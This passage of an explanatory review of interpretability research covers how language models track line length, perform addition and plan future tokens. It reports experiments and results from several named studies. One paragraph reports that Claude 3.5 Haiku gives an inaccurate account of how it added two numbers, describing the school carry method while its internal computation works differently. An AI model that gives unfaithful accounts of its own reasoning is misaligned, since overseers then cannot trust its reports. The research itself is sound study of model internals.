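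The researchers then used their account of the mechanism to predict a mistake. Some of the heads that normally attend from one line break to the previous one also attend to "@@", which marks the start of a section in git diffs, a common format for listing changes to code. In a git diff, it may make sense to start counting from "@@" instead of the line break. Inserting "@@" into the "aluminum" passage without changing the line length drew the heads' attention to the symbols and disrupted the model's prediction of a line break.

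Gurnee and colleagues call this a visual illusion, by analogy with drawings where arrowheads make a line look longer or shorter than it is. To check how specific the effect was, they inserted 180 pairs of characters at the same places. Most pairs had a moderate effect, and the line break usually remained the most probable token. A few pairs disrupted the prediction much more, and most of these also come from code or act as separators, such as "}}", "||" and ">>". Pairs that drew more attention away from the line breaks tended to reduce the probability of a break more.

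The illusion also worked when the researchers asked the model directly which of two pieces of text was shorter. Inserting "@@" changed the answer, but when the text after the symbols was itself longer than the alternative, the model chose the alternative. This would be expected if the count restarts at "@@".

Researchers could not have predicted these mistakes from a probe, because a probe shows that a count is present but not which tokens produce it. The illusions also show that the model has learned a method that usually works in its training data, not a general procedure for measuring text.

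### Line breaks in open models

Claude 3.5 Haiku is a closed model, so outside researchers cannot examine its activations. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) looked for the same mechanism in models with publicly available weights. The researchers took 1,000 web documents without line breaks, wrapped them at 150 characters, and checked whether each model's most probable token contained a line break where one was due. They also trained a linear probe at every layer to predict the character count.

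| Model | Line breaks predicted | Best layer for the probe | Probe $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 77.9% | 11 | 0.868 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | 5 | 0.852 |
| Pythia-410m | 63.8% | 6 | 0.724 |
| Pythia-160m | 36.1% | 3 | 0.744 |
| GPT-2 | 12.3% to 19.7%, depending on size | 6 | 0.363 |

Size alone does not explain the differences. The largest GPT-2 model predicted 19.7% of the breaks, while Pythia-410m, which has about a quarter as many parameters, predicted 63.8%. T-Tech suggests that training data matters more, especially how much formatted text it contains. This is plausible, but the study did not test it. The model families also differ in their tokens and design, so a proper test would require training the same network on data with and without fixed-width text.

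In the seven open models that T-Tech probed, the probes worked best in deeper layers than in Haiku, where the count was already clear after the second layer. The best layer was never one of the first two; it was usually between layers 3 and 6, and was as late as layer 18 in Gemma-3-4B.

A model's probe score is also a poor guide to how well it predicts line breaks. Probes read the character count slightly better from Pythia-160m than from Pythia-410m, but the larger model predicted far more of the breaks. Pythia-410m must be better at another part of the task, such as finding the line width, guessing the next word or using the count.

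T-Tech found helix-like curves in the stronger models. One full turn spanned about 155 characters in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B. That is close to the line width in the test, so the length of a turn may depend on the range of character counts the researchers averaged over rather than being a fixed property of the models.

T-Tech's probes could not show whether these models use the count, but a later experiment showed that Llama-3.1-8B does. Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, found the clearest count at layer 5 of that model, as T-Tech had. Three dimensions accounted for 96.8% of the variance between the average activations for different counts. Removing them greatly increased the model's line-break errors, while removing three random dimensions had little or no effect.

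Todd and colleagues also used the curve to train the model. The original Llama placed line breaks an average of 13.5 characters from the correct position, on lines of up to 300 characters. The researchers fine-tuned it to bring its layer 5 activations closer to an ideal helix, without scoring its predictions. This reduced the average error to 7.3 characters, compared with 4.6 after ordinary fine-tuning on line-break predictions.

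This is good evidence that the count matters for the prediction, but the helix does not account for the whole improvement. When Todd and colleagues copied only the improved helix into the original model, the error fell only from 13.5 to 12.9 characters. Ordinary fine-tuning also made the helix only slightly more regular, even though it produced the best predictions. Both kinds of training must therefore have changed other parts of the computation.

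The count may also form its clearest curve in different layers from those where it most affects the output. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) examined Gemma 3 4B on passages from *Pride and Prejudice*. The average activations for different counts formed a clear spiral only in layers 18 to 22, but the dimensions representing the count had a stronger effect on the output in layers 0 to 5. They also found that seven of the eight clearest position features at layer 20 closely followed the activity of a single neuron. At least in that model, much of the count is visible without a separate feature dictionary.

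### Counting down in other tasks

The rotation that boundary heads perform also appears in a different model and a wider range of tasks. In *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026) asked Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to write sentences with a given number of words. Three attention heads in layer 18 read the requested length, and their combined output grew stronger as the end of the sentence approached. Like the boundary heads in Haiku, the three heads respond over different but overlapping ranges.

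The same heads work when the prompt does not state a length. When the researchers gave the model two random strings of equal length and the start of a third, it predicted that the third would end at about the same length. In prompts with strings of 30 to 50 characters, they then replaced the activations at the ends of the first two strings with activations from strings of 10 to 24 characters. The model now predicted that the third string would end at about the shorter length, so it must store the target length at the end of each earlier string, much as Haiku stores the line width at line breaks.

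These heads represent the target length and the current position on two similar curves, which match best when the position has reached the target. Dunefsky and colleagues also found the heads active in table formatting and at the ends of tweets quoted in news articles. Their study extends the finding to another company's model, but it is not an independent replication, because two of the three researchers had worked on the Haiku study.

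### The uses of the count

Haiku also uses line length to predict what comes after a line break. If a line ends nine characters before the limit, the next word must have at least nine letters, because a shorter word would have fit on the line, along with the space before it. Gurnee and colleagues found features that record how much room was left when a line ended, which can help the model predict the first word of the next line.

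Haiku therefore estimates a character count that is not given in any single token. It computes the count from many tokens, compares it with a second estimate and uses the result to determine its output. Describing the model as a table of which words tend to follow which would leave this out. However, every use of the count that researchers have found in Haiku helps it predict a token, and removing the count raises the loss mainly where a line break is due. This fits the calculation that tracking line length can remove most of the loss from predicting breaks. The writer Scott Alexander has used the case in an argument about what models are, but the experiments only establish what Haiku computes and how this affects its predictions.

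## How models add

Researchers who traced addition through language models found intermediate steps, which a model would not need if it had memorised the answer to a prompt such as "36+59=". They disagree about how to describe those steps and whether the steps amount to an algorithm.

### The Clock method

The first detailed accounts came from studies of small transformers trained only on modular addition, which keeps the remainder after a sum is divided by a fixed number. On a clock, for example, five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock, because 14 divided by 12 leaves 2. *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) described how one-layer transformers use angles to solve this task. Zhong and colleagues named the method the Clock later that year.

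The Clock uses the same kind of circle that researchers have found in number representations. If a number $a$ is at the angle $\alpha = 2\pi a/T$ and $b$ is at $\beta = 2\pi b/T$, their sum is at $\alpha + \beta$. The network's activations contain the coordinates of the two points rather than the angles, but trigonometry gives the coordinates of the sum:

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta$$

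$$\sin(\alpha+\beta) = \sin\alpha\cos\beta + \cos\alpha\sin\beta$$

For example, 6 + 9 can be computed on a circle of period 10. The number 6 is at 216°, with coordinates (−0.809, −0.588), and 9 is at 324°, with coordinates (0.809, −0.588). The first formula gives (−0.809)(0.809) − (−0.588)(−0.588), which is −1, and the second gives 0. The point (−1, 0) is at 180°, the position of 5, which is the last digit of 15. Both formulas multiply a coordinate of one number by a coordinate of the other. A weighted sum of the coordinates cannot do this, so the network needs its non-linear parts.

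Zhong and colleagues found that some transformers trained on modular addition use a different method, which they called the Pizza. Kantamneni and Tegmark mention this result as a sign of how hard it is to decode even small models. Numbers on a circle can be added in more than one way. For example, the midpoint between the points for 6 and 9 lies in the direction of 270°. Doubling that angle gives 540°, a full turn plus 180°, which is again the position of 5. Finding number circles in a network therefore doesn't establish what calculation the network performs with them.

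Kantamneni and Tegmark argue that three ordinary language models add by applying a form of the Clock to the helix they found in the models' number representations. They looked most closely at GPT-J, which gets 80.5% of sums of two numbers below 100 right. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for both numbers to the last position of the prompt. MLPs in layers 14 to 18 turn these helices into a helix for the sum, and MLPs in layers 19 to 27 turn that helix into scores for the possible answers.

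To test this, the researchers replaced the activations at the last position with those a helix formula predicts for the sum. At some layers, this nine-parameter formula preserved the model's answer better than a 27-dimensional PCA approximation of the real activations. The result is good evidence that GPT-J represents the sum on a helix, but weaker evidence that it uses the Clock method to compute the sum, because any method that puts its result on the helix would pass the test.

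### Two paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Ameisen and colleagues started from features instead of number representations. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "calc: 36+59=" and computed an attribution graph for its answer, 95. They also recorded each feature's activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 to find out what the feature responds to.

The graph shows separate calculations running in parallel. One uses approximate sizes, so a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60 activates a feature for a sum near 92. Another uses only the last digits, so a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 activates a feature for a sum ending in 5. Later features combine the two results into 95. The full graph also has a path of intermediate precision.

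The estimate can be quite rough. Any estimate between 90 and 100, including 92, would lead to 95, because 95 is the closest number ending in 5. The estimate is of the whole sum, so it already includes the ten from 6 + 9, and the model doesn't need a separate step to carry the one.

Ameisen and colleagues call features for particular pairs, such as 6 + 9, lookup-table features. Haiku has in effect memorised the addition table for single digits, as many people have. The researchers also give a mathematical reason for this step. A feature becomes active when a weighted sum of its inputs passes a threshold. If $u(a)$ is what the first number contributes to that sum and $v(b)$ is what the second contributes, then

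$$[u(1)+v(4)] + [u(2)+v(3)] = [u(1)+v(3)] + [u(2)+v(4)]$$

Suppose a feature adds a contribution from each number and is active when the total passes a threshold. A feature meaning "the sum is 5" should be active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. However, the totals for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 are made from the same four contributions, so at least one of them must also pass the threshold, and the feature would be active for a wrong sum. The network therefore cannot get from two separate numbers to a general sum feature in one step. It can first recognise particular combinations and then activate the same sum feature for all those with the same result.

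The researchers tested the graph by reversing the sign of groups of features. Reversing the features for the final 6 of 36 weakened the last-digit path but left the estimate mostly intact, and Haiku confidently answered 98, as if it had added 9 and 9. However, reversing the features for the final 9 of 59 gave 91, not the 92 that 6 + 6 would suggest, and Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into the exact digits. Reversing the features for approximate size weakened the estimate but did not affect the last-digit path. The two paths therefore seem largely independent, although the researchers typically chose the layers where an intervention had the greatest effect.

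### Addition in ordinary text

The feature for 6 + 9 is also active in texts that contain no plus sign. Lindsey and colleagues found it active in a table of astronomical measurements, where each observation lasted 38 or 39 minutes. One observation began at minute 6, and the feature was active where Haiku had to predict the end time, minute 45. The feature was also active in a financial table where costs rose by a regular amount from row to row.

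In another case, the model had to predict the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal was founded in 1960, so the correct year was 1959 + 36 = 1995. The attribution graph contained features for journals founded around 1960 and for journals founded in years ending in 0, as well as five features that also appear in the graphs for simple sums. Replacing the feature for 6 + 9 with one for 9 + 9 changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998.

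Replacing an addition feature changed the last digit as addition predicts, which would not have happened if Haiku had simply memorised the years of common citations. The example also shows why training on ordinary text can favour learning to add, since citations and tables often contain sums that nobody has written out. Lindsey and colleagues did not establish how the model detects that such a text requires addition or how it selects the numbers to add.

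Sometimes the model computes a sum that is not its next token. For example, Haiku completes the line of code "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==" with 27. The features for 4 + 5 push it towards answering 9. When other features indicate that the expression has more steps, the features for 4 + 5 also activate later features that use 9 as an intermediate result.

Haiku does not describe its method accurately. Lindsey and colleagues asked it for 36 + 59 in one word and then asked how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added the ones, "carried the 1", and added the tens. The attribution graph for this prompt contained the same estimates and lookup-table features as before. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that Haiku learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, but learned to add through a different process. The comparison covers only a sum that Haiku answered without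 writing out any steps.

### Magnitudes, remainders and digits

Other studies also found a combination of approximate and exact partial results, but they attribute these to different parts of the network. Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, examined GPT-2-XL after fine-tuning it on sums of numbers up to 260. It got 99.74% of new sums right. The provisional answers the researchers read from layers 20 to 30 were usually wrong but often within 10 of the correct answer.

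They then converted the output of each MLP and attention part into scores for the possible answers. For 15 + 93 = 108, most MLPs favoured numbers near 108, and the one in layer 33 favoured even numbers. Nearly all attention parts favoured numbers that leave the correct remainder when divided by some small number.

The researchers used a Fourier transform to separate these contributions into waves. A wave of period 2 can favour all even numbers equally, while a wave of period 520 favours a broad range around 108 without picking out the exact answer. Added together, the five largest waves in the model's final scores peaked at 108.

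Zhou and colleagues tested the division of labour by filtering out some of the waves. Accuracy did not fall when they removed short-period waves from the MLPs or long-period waves from the attention parts. They conclude that MLPs mainly estimate the size of the answer and attention mainly finds its remainders.

Kantamneni and Tegmark found a different division of work in GPT-J, where MLPs did most of the calculation and attention mainly moved the two numbers to where the MLPs could use them. Both findings may be correct, since GPT-2-XL is smaller and was specially trained on addition, but neither shows how transformers in general divide the work.

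Zhou and colleagues also trained a network of the same design from scratch on addition alone. It developed no short-period waves and was less accurate. When they gave it token embeddings from a model pretrained on text, it reached perfect accuracy on new sums, so something learned in pretraining helped it add exactly.

Baeumel and colleagues describe the calculation in terms of decimal digits. For the units, tens and hundreds positions, they selected the MLP neurons whose activity best distinguished the pairs of digits being added there. While a model processed 347 + 231 = 578, they gave the units neurons the activity they had during 261 + 512 = 773. The model's answer changed to 573, which has the units digit of the second sum and the other digits of the first.

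In Llama 3 8B, such replacements produced exactly the intended answer in 51% of cases for units, 33% for tens and 68.5% for hundreds. The rates were lower in the 70-billion-parameter version, between 15% and 33.5%. When the interventions worked, they usually affected only the intended digit. But in Llama 3 8B, the groups of neurons included on average about 60% of the MLP neurons in each layer examined, so the method shows that digits can change separately but gives little detail about how the network computes them.

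### Carrying between columns

Baeumel and colleagues chose mostly sums that needed no carry. In a further experiment, they took the units neurons' activity from 347 + 415, where 7 + 5 produces a carry, and inserted it while the model computed 347 + 231. If these neurons also handled the carry, the answer should have been 582. The probability of 572 rose much more than that of 582, so another part of the network probably handles carries.

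In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied carrying in Qwen3-4B, which writes numbers one digit at a time from left to right. They gave it 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers. To write each digit correctly, the model must account for any carry from the columns to the right, whose digits it hasn't written yet.

Wen and colleagues propose that the model estimates this carry as a continuous quantity. If $r_{p+j}$ is the sum of the digits in the column $j$ places to the right of position $p$, the carry potential is

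$$\Phi_p = \sum_j \frac{r_{p+j}}{10^j}$$

The correct carry is the carry potential rounded down. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens column adds up to 14 and the units column to 11, so the carry potential for the hundreds digit is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51, and the carry is 1. The hundreds column adds up to 5, and adding the carry gives the 6 in 651.

An estimate of 1.51 can be off by quite a lot and still give the right carry, but an estimate of 1.95 cannot. Wen and colleagues assume that the model's estimate has a normally distributed error with standard deviation $\sigma$. The probability of a wrong carry is then

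$$P(\text{error} \mid \Phi) = Q\left(\frac{\delta}{\sigma}\right) + Q\left(\frac{1-\delta}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\delta$ is the fractional part of $\Phi$ and $Q(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds $x$. The best fit to the model's mistakes was $\sigma \approx 0.05$. With that value, the probability of a wrong carry is about 16% at a potential of 1.95 and practically zero at 1.51. The real errors followed this pattern fairly closely ($R^2$ = 0.80), with most of them near whole numbers.

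Probes on the final layer could often recover the correct digit even when the model wrote the wrong one. The researchers used separate probes for the column sum and the carry potential to fix answers that were inconsistent with both, which raised the share of correct digits from 86.3% to 89.6%. Carries are the main source of error, since in a related test with a simpler correction rule, supplying the true carry raised accuracy to 96.0%, while supplying the true column sum raised it only to 90.5%.

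The study also includes a less informative intervention. The researchers pushed final-layer activations from states where the model writes 4 towards states where it writes 5, so the change in output is unsurprising. States close to a carry threshold did need a smaller push, as the theory predicts. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that they have not identified the circuit that computes the carry potential.

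An approximate magnitude would resolve carries in both Haiku and Qwen, although Haiku seems to apply it to the whole answer and Qwen to one digit at a time. It also explains mistakes in carrying when the digits to the right add up to nearly enough for another carry. Someone following the school method carefully would not make these mistakes, because such carries are no harder to determine with that method.

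### Adding months

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama-3.1-8B uses ordinary addition to answer "what month is six months after August?" It turns August into 8, adds 6 to get 14, and then converts 14 into February. Language models represent the months as points on a circle, so a model could instead answer by moving six places around that circle.

To find where the model combines the month and the number, the researchers first trained a method to identify the part of the activations that carries each piece of information. They located the combination in the MLP of layer 18, at the last position of the prompt. The same layer combined the inputs for weekdays, hours and plain addition. If the model used a circle of months to calculate the answer, the circle should be present there, but probes could not reliably find such circles at the last position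 until layers 22 to 25.

Feucht and colleagues then copied the relevant part of the activations from the prompt "6+8=" into questions about months. The model tended to answer February. With other sums, it gave the month matching the sum about as often as it normally answers such questions correctly. Similar tests with weekdays and hours produced the expected answer at least 40% of the time.

Copying activations from months questions into addition prompts gave clearer evidence of a numerical sum. With activations from "six months after August", the model answered 14 (8 + 6). Across the months questions, it gave the expected number in over 60% of cases, counting answers exactly 100 too high, such as 114. It never answered with a month. Questions with sums of 3 and 15 produced different numbers, although both sums lead to March and would be the same point on a circle of twelve.

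The model can also compute the right sum but give the wrong month. When it incorrectly answered a months question, such as "twenty months after October", copying its activations into an addition prompt recovered the correct sum 63% of the time. In those cases, the error must have come from converting the number into a month, which Feucht and colleagues did not trace.

Much of the addition depends on 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the MLP neurons in layer 18. Switching them off lowered accuracy on plain addition from 95% to 24%. Switching off all the other neurons in that MLP instead left accuracy at 86%. The 28 include all the neurons that mattered most for months and weekdays, and all but one of those that mattered most for hours.

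The 28 neurons form groups that respond with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Each group computes the sum's position on one circle. In "four hours after 18:00", for example, each group's combined output points to the position of 22. Two neurons distinguish odd from even sums, and switching off both made the model more likely to give a neighbouring wrong answer.

Seventeen of the 28 neurons multiply a signal from the starting month, day or hour by a signal from the number to be added. The Clock formulas also require such products, but Feucht and colleagues do not show that the neurons calculate those formulas. On plain addition, each signal already depended on both numbers.

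In another test, the researchers trained probes on plain addition to detect the circles, then used the probes' directions to change the sum in questions about months, weekdays and hours. For example, changing the sum for "four months after March" from 7 to 6 should produce June instead of July. The intervention generally worked, but the researchers had to make the circular signals ten times their normal size. They think this may mean that the circles alone are not enough to override later computation. Such large changes could also affect the model in ways that normal activations do not. The experiments that copied activations or switched neurons off did not enlarge the signals, so they are better evidence that the model uses a shared sum.

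The study tests one model on questions that require counting forwards. It does not test counting backwards, as in "What month is four months before July?", or finding the number of months between two dates.

### An algorithm or a bag of heuristics

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) argue that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics" rather than a coherent algorithm. On this account, each of a small set of neurons responds to a simple pattern in the numbers or the result. One neuron might respond to results between 200 and 290, and another to results that have a remainder of 4 when divided by 5. Each neuron makes some answers more likely, and together they usually favour the correct one.

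The other studies found much of the same evidence. Haiku's features for "near 92" and "ends in 5" are heuristics of this kind, and Ameisen and colleagues report that almost none of its features represent the complete answer until the last layers. But they also traced how simple features combine into more precise ones, so they prefer the term "graph of heuristics".

The disagreement is partly about how to describe the same neurons. A neuron that responds to even results can be described as a heuristic, as part of a circuit for the units digit, or as a Fourier feature of period 2. Baeumel and colleagues looked at the 20 most selective neurons for each digit position in ten layers of Llama 3 8B. They found a neuron for even results in the units group and one for results from 900 to 999 in the hundreds group. They suggest that the heuristics may be fragments of digit circuits, but describe this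 part of their study as small and preliminary.

Other differences are empirical. Haiku has features for results that begin with 9 or 95, which a few repeating waves cannot describe, so the Clock cannot be a complete account of how that model adds. Studies also disagree about the size of the circuit. Feucht and colleagues found that 28 neurons in one layer account for most of that layer's contribution to addition, while Baeumel and colleagues included more than half the neurons in several layers of a closely related model. Feucht and colleagues selected neurons that write strongly to the part of the activations containing the sum, which may have excluded some that matter for large numbers. Baeumel and colleagues selected neurons whose activity varies with the digits, whether or not they contribute much to the answer.

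The groups of neurons in Llama are more orderly than a "bag of heuristics", because neurons with the same period work together across the whole range of sums. But the algorithm taught in school gives exact answers for numbers of any length, while GPT-J gets about a fifth of two-digit sums wrong and Qwen makes predictable errors near the threshold for a carry. The evidence best supports a systematic but inexact method that combines rough magnitudes with remainders or digits. Even a bag of heuristics would have to derive properties of the sum from two separate numbers, which is more than recalling which token usually follows an equals sign.

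### What attribution graphs miss

The account of addition in Haiku relies on attribution graphs, which gave Lindsey and colleagues satisfying insight on only about a quarter of their prompts. The addition circuit therefore does not show how much of the model's behaviour can be explained as clearly.

Many of the failures come from attention. Given a text that mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after "Aunt", Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph shows that the earlier "Sally" influenced the prediction, but not that the model attended to that word because it followed "Aunt". In a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph shows that the model chose option B because a feature had marked it as correct, but not how the model identified 1945 as the right year.

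The substitute for the model's MLPs also leaves part of their output unexplained, with a normalised error that averaged 21.7% for Haiku. When a request to write malware was deliberately misspelled, the graph showed nearly nothing at the garbled words except uninterpretable correction terms, so Ameisen and colleagues could not trace why the model refused. The graphs also omit inactive features, although a model's response may depend on a feature having been suppressed.

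Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes to the activations in a substitute model and the original to see how closely the substitute works like the original. The effects were reasonably similar one layer later, but the differences grew considerably over the following layers. Interventions can confirm the main steps of a circuit, such as the separate paths for magnitude and last digit, but the researchers' tests were too coarse to confirm every connection.

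Features involved in addition are unusually easy to check, because researchers can test each one on every pair of two-digit numbers. Before Ameisen and colleagues did this, they had labelled features from examples of text and made numerous mistakes. For instance, they thought a feature for adding 6 and 9 represented any sum ending in 5. For most features in ordinary language, researchers have no complete set of inputs that could expose such an error.

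## Preparing for words several tokens ahead

To place a line break, Claude 3.5 Haiku uses a prediction of the word that will follow it. That word lies beyond the next token, although pretraining scores each prediction only on the next token. Such training can still lead a network to look ahead, because accurately predicting the next token often depends on what comes after it, and because training also adjusts the computation at each step according to how well the network predicts later tokens.

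### Why next-token training is not short-sighted

Suppose the next word in a sentence about someone's job is "a" or "an", and the noun after it will be "accountant" with probability 0.7, "doctor" with probability 0.2 or "lawyer" with probability 0.1. The correct probability for "an" is 0.7, and a predictor can work this out only by considering the nouns. In general, the probability of a token is the total probability of all the continuations that start with it. The network in Cao and Vempala's proof goes through all of them, which would take too long in practice, but a real network can lower its loss by considering a few likely words.

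Training can also favour computations that help only later. A transformer uses the same weights $\theta$ at every position. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, treat them as separate copies, with $\theta_i$ for position $i$, to see where each adjustment comes from. If $\ell_j$ is the loss at position $j$, the gradient of the total loss over $T$ positions is

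$$\nabla_\theta L = \sum_{i=1}^{T} \sum_{j=i}^{T} \nabla_{\theta_i} \ell_j$$

The terms with $j = i$ improve each position's own prediction. The terms with $j > i$ exist because later positions attend to earlier ones and use the information stored there. These terms make the computation at position $i$ more useful for predictions at position $j$, even if it doesn't improve the prediction at $i$.

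These terms reward a network for storing information that will help it predict later text, but not for writing text that is easy to continue, because in pretraining the later text comes from the data whatever the network predicts. In reinforcement learning, the network's own tokens determine the reward for the whole answer, so training can favour a token because of what it leads to.

### Preparation or by-product

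Probes can predict some later tokens from a network's current activations. Wu and colleagues offer two explanations, which they call pre-caching and breadcrumbs. In pre-caching, the network computes something because it will help with a later prediction, even though it is irrelevant to the current one. In breadcrumbs, the network computes what helps most with the current prediction, and this happens to help with later ones too. For example, recognising that a text is a recipe helps to predict the next word and many of the words after it.

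To separate the two, the researchers trained "myopic" transformers by removing the terms with $j > i$ from the gradient. Such a network can still attend to earlier positions, but training never adjusts the computation there to help later ones. The myopia gap is the difference in loss between the best myopic network and the best ordinary one. If the gap were zero, a network could predict just as well by computing at each position only what helps predict the next token there.

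Wu and colleagues first built a task that should require preparation. At each position $n$, the network receives a random number $x_n$ and a switch $z_n$, which is 1 with probability $p$ and otherwise 0. The correct output is

$$y_n = z_n \sum_{i=1}^{10} \sin(10\,x_{n-i}) + (1 - z_n)\,x_n$$

If the switch is 0, the network only has to repeat the current number. If it is 1, the network has to add up $\sin(10x)$ for the previous ten numbers. Neither case requires the sine of the current number at that position. But a two-layer transformer that calculates sines only after the switch turns out to be 1 has to calculate all ten at once in its last layer. If it calculates one at every position instead, it only has to add them up.

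The ordinary transformers calculated the sines in advance. A linear probe could read the sine of the current number after the first layer, and the probe could not have calculated the sine itself, because $\sin(10x)$ has almost no linear relationship with $x$. The ordinary networks' losses, divided by $p$, were between 0.003 and 0.096. The same figure for the myopic networks was between 0.97 and 1.26, and always answering zero gives 1.26. The ordinary networks calculated the sines in advance even when $p$ was 0.01, although there was a 90% chance that a given sine would not be used at any later position.

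The gap was much smaller for ordinary text. The researchers trained networks with the architecture of the smallest GPT-2 from scratch on 4.6 million passages of up to 64 tokens. The ordinary network reached a loss of 3.28 nats per token and the myopic one 3.40. A network that could not use earlier tokens at all did much worse, at 5.33, so the myopic network got about 94% of the benefit of earlier tokens without any training to prepare for later ones. The myopic network also predicted better than the ordinary one at the start of a text.

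Wu and colleagues also measured how much preparing for later tokens worsens the ordinary network's prediction of the next one. They trained another network only to predict the next token and gave it the ordinary network's activations for all earlier positions. Its loss was 3.26, only about 0.02 nats per token lower than the ordinary network's.

In the Pythia family, the gap grew with size from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The researchers did not have enough data to train the larger models from scratch, so they continued training existing ones. The myopic versions therefore started with any preparation the original training had produced. The passages were again only 64 tokens long, which leaves little room for preparation to help. Both choices could make the gap look smaller than it is. The results support a mostly breadcrumbs explanation for small models, but they leave open how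 much preparation larger models do.

### Rhymes in Claude 3.5 Haiku

A rhyming poem is a good test because the last word of a line has to fit both the rhyme and the sense. A model could write word by word and look for a rhyme only at the end of the line, but by then there might be no word that fits both. When Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

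The attribution graph for "rabbit" led back to the line-break token before the second line. At that token, before Haiku had written any of the new line, features for the sound of "grab it" had activated features for "rabbit" and "habit". The researchers had expected Haiku to improvise.

Suppressing the "rabbit" features at the line break made Haiku end the line with "habit" instead. The researchers also suppressed the features for both words while adding one for "green" from another poem, and tried this at different tokens. The last word changed only when they intervened at the line break. The "rabbit" and "habit" features are inactive at the other tokens, so suppressing them there could hardly have had an effect, but adding "green" could have.

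The planned word also affected the words before it. In the graph for "like", the "rabbit" features promoted comparison features, which are active before phrases such as "like a". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", Haiku wrote a transition that suited "habit". This influence is stronger evidence of planning than the rhyme, because a model could store a rhyme in advance and still write the rest of the line without taking it into account.

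In a random sample of 25 poems, Lindsey and colleagues injected the features for "rabbit" or "green", and Haiku ended the line with the injected word in 70% of cases. After a first line about the moon's "gentle light", Haiku wrote about a meadow's "verdant green" or the path of "a lone white rabbit", depending on the injected word. Neither ending rhymes with "light", so the injected word overrode the rhyme. One of the published successes ends in "hare", which suggests that the "rabbit" feature carries some of the word's meaning as well as its spelling.

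The injections show that Haiku can write towards a word that is active at the line break, but not how often it does so without an injection. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Haiku may not always plan, or the feature dictionary may lack some of the words. The "rabbit" features look like pre-caching, since they are active where the next token is "His" but are useful mainly for later words. The study did not test how training produced them.

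### Planning in open models

*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) turned the rhyming study into a more general test. To count as planning a later word, a model must have a feature that promotes that word. Suppressing the feature must change the next token and at least one other token before the planned word, and must also remove the planned word from the output. If the feature affects the word only when the model writes it, the model counts as improvising.

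The researchers gave Haiku's couplet to instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B, a widely studied open model with about two billion parameters. The model wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", and no feature passed the test. The features that promote "habit" mattered only at the last word, where features for the sound combined with features for compulsion, as in "had to grab". A plausible rhyme is therefore not evidence that a model planned it.

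The same model sometimes planned when it wrote code. Among 60 short Python tasks it could solve, the test found planning in 13 and improvisation in 11, and was inconclusive for the rest. One task was to sort a list of pairs by their second item. The solution includes the expression "x[1]", because Python counts from zero. A feature that promotes "1" was already active when the model predicted the comma several tokens earlier. Suppressing that feature made the model close the bracket instead of adding the comma, and its program failed.

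Other examples are less convincing. In a task that requires a formula for tetrahedral numbers, the researchers traced a planned "2" to a first-layer feature active at the word "find" in the task description. The model had probably not worked out the formula by then, so suppressing the feature may have disrupted something else. Nainani and colleagues acknowledge that some features passed the test even though most of the words they promoted were unrelated to the task.

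They also tested the base model, which had not been instruction-tuned. It solved all 11 improvised tasks but only 7 of the 13 planned ones. In the formula task, some of its features promoted the correct "2" and others promoted a minus sign that led to a wrong formula. When the researchers suppressed the minus sign, the base model wrote the correct formula. This suggests that pretraining alone can produce planning, and that later training helps the model plan for the right token. The experiments on Haiku could not have shown this, because that model had already been through post-training.

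Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, used a similar definition of planning to study Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Planning on simple tasks, such as choosing between "a" and "an", improved with size. In the models that planned, features for an upcoming word such as "accountant" caused the model to write "an". The models with 4 and 8 billion parameters had only the beginnings of this mechanism. In couplets, the models often identified a rhyme ahead of time, but even the large ones seldom planned far ahead.

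Other studies disagree about how closely open models resemble Haiku. *What's the plan?* (2026) examined rhymes and answers to questions in Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, and reported planning circuits that parallel Haiku's. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) tested more specifically whether models move information about the rhyme to the line break and use it there. Probes could read this information at the line break in three families of models, and more clearly in larger models. But none of the Qwen3 models, up to 32 billion parameters, or the Llama-3 models, up to 70 billion, relied on it. They kept using the last word of the first line throughout the second.

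A model that attends to "grab it" when it produces the rhyme does not have to select "rabbit" in advance. So the Llama and Qwen results are another case where a probe finds information that the model does not seem to use. They also show that a large model does not necessarily plan rhymes as Haiku does. *Where's the Plan?* concludes that the mechanism depends on particular combinations of size and architecture.

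### Predicting a response from the prompt

Some researchers claim that models plan much more than a word. In *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) recorded the activations of models with 7 or 8 billion parameters at the end of a prompt, before the models had written any of the response. They trained small neural networks as probes on these activations to predict properties of the response, such as its length, the number of steps in a solution, the animal a story would introduce, and the answer the model would choose after explaining its reasoning. They also tried to predict whether an answer would be correct.

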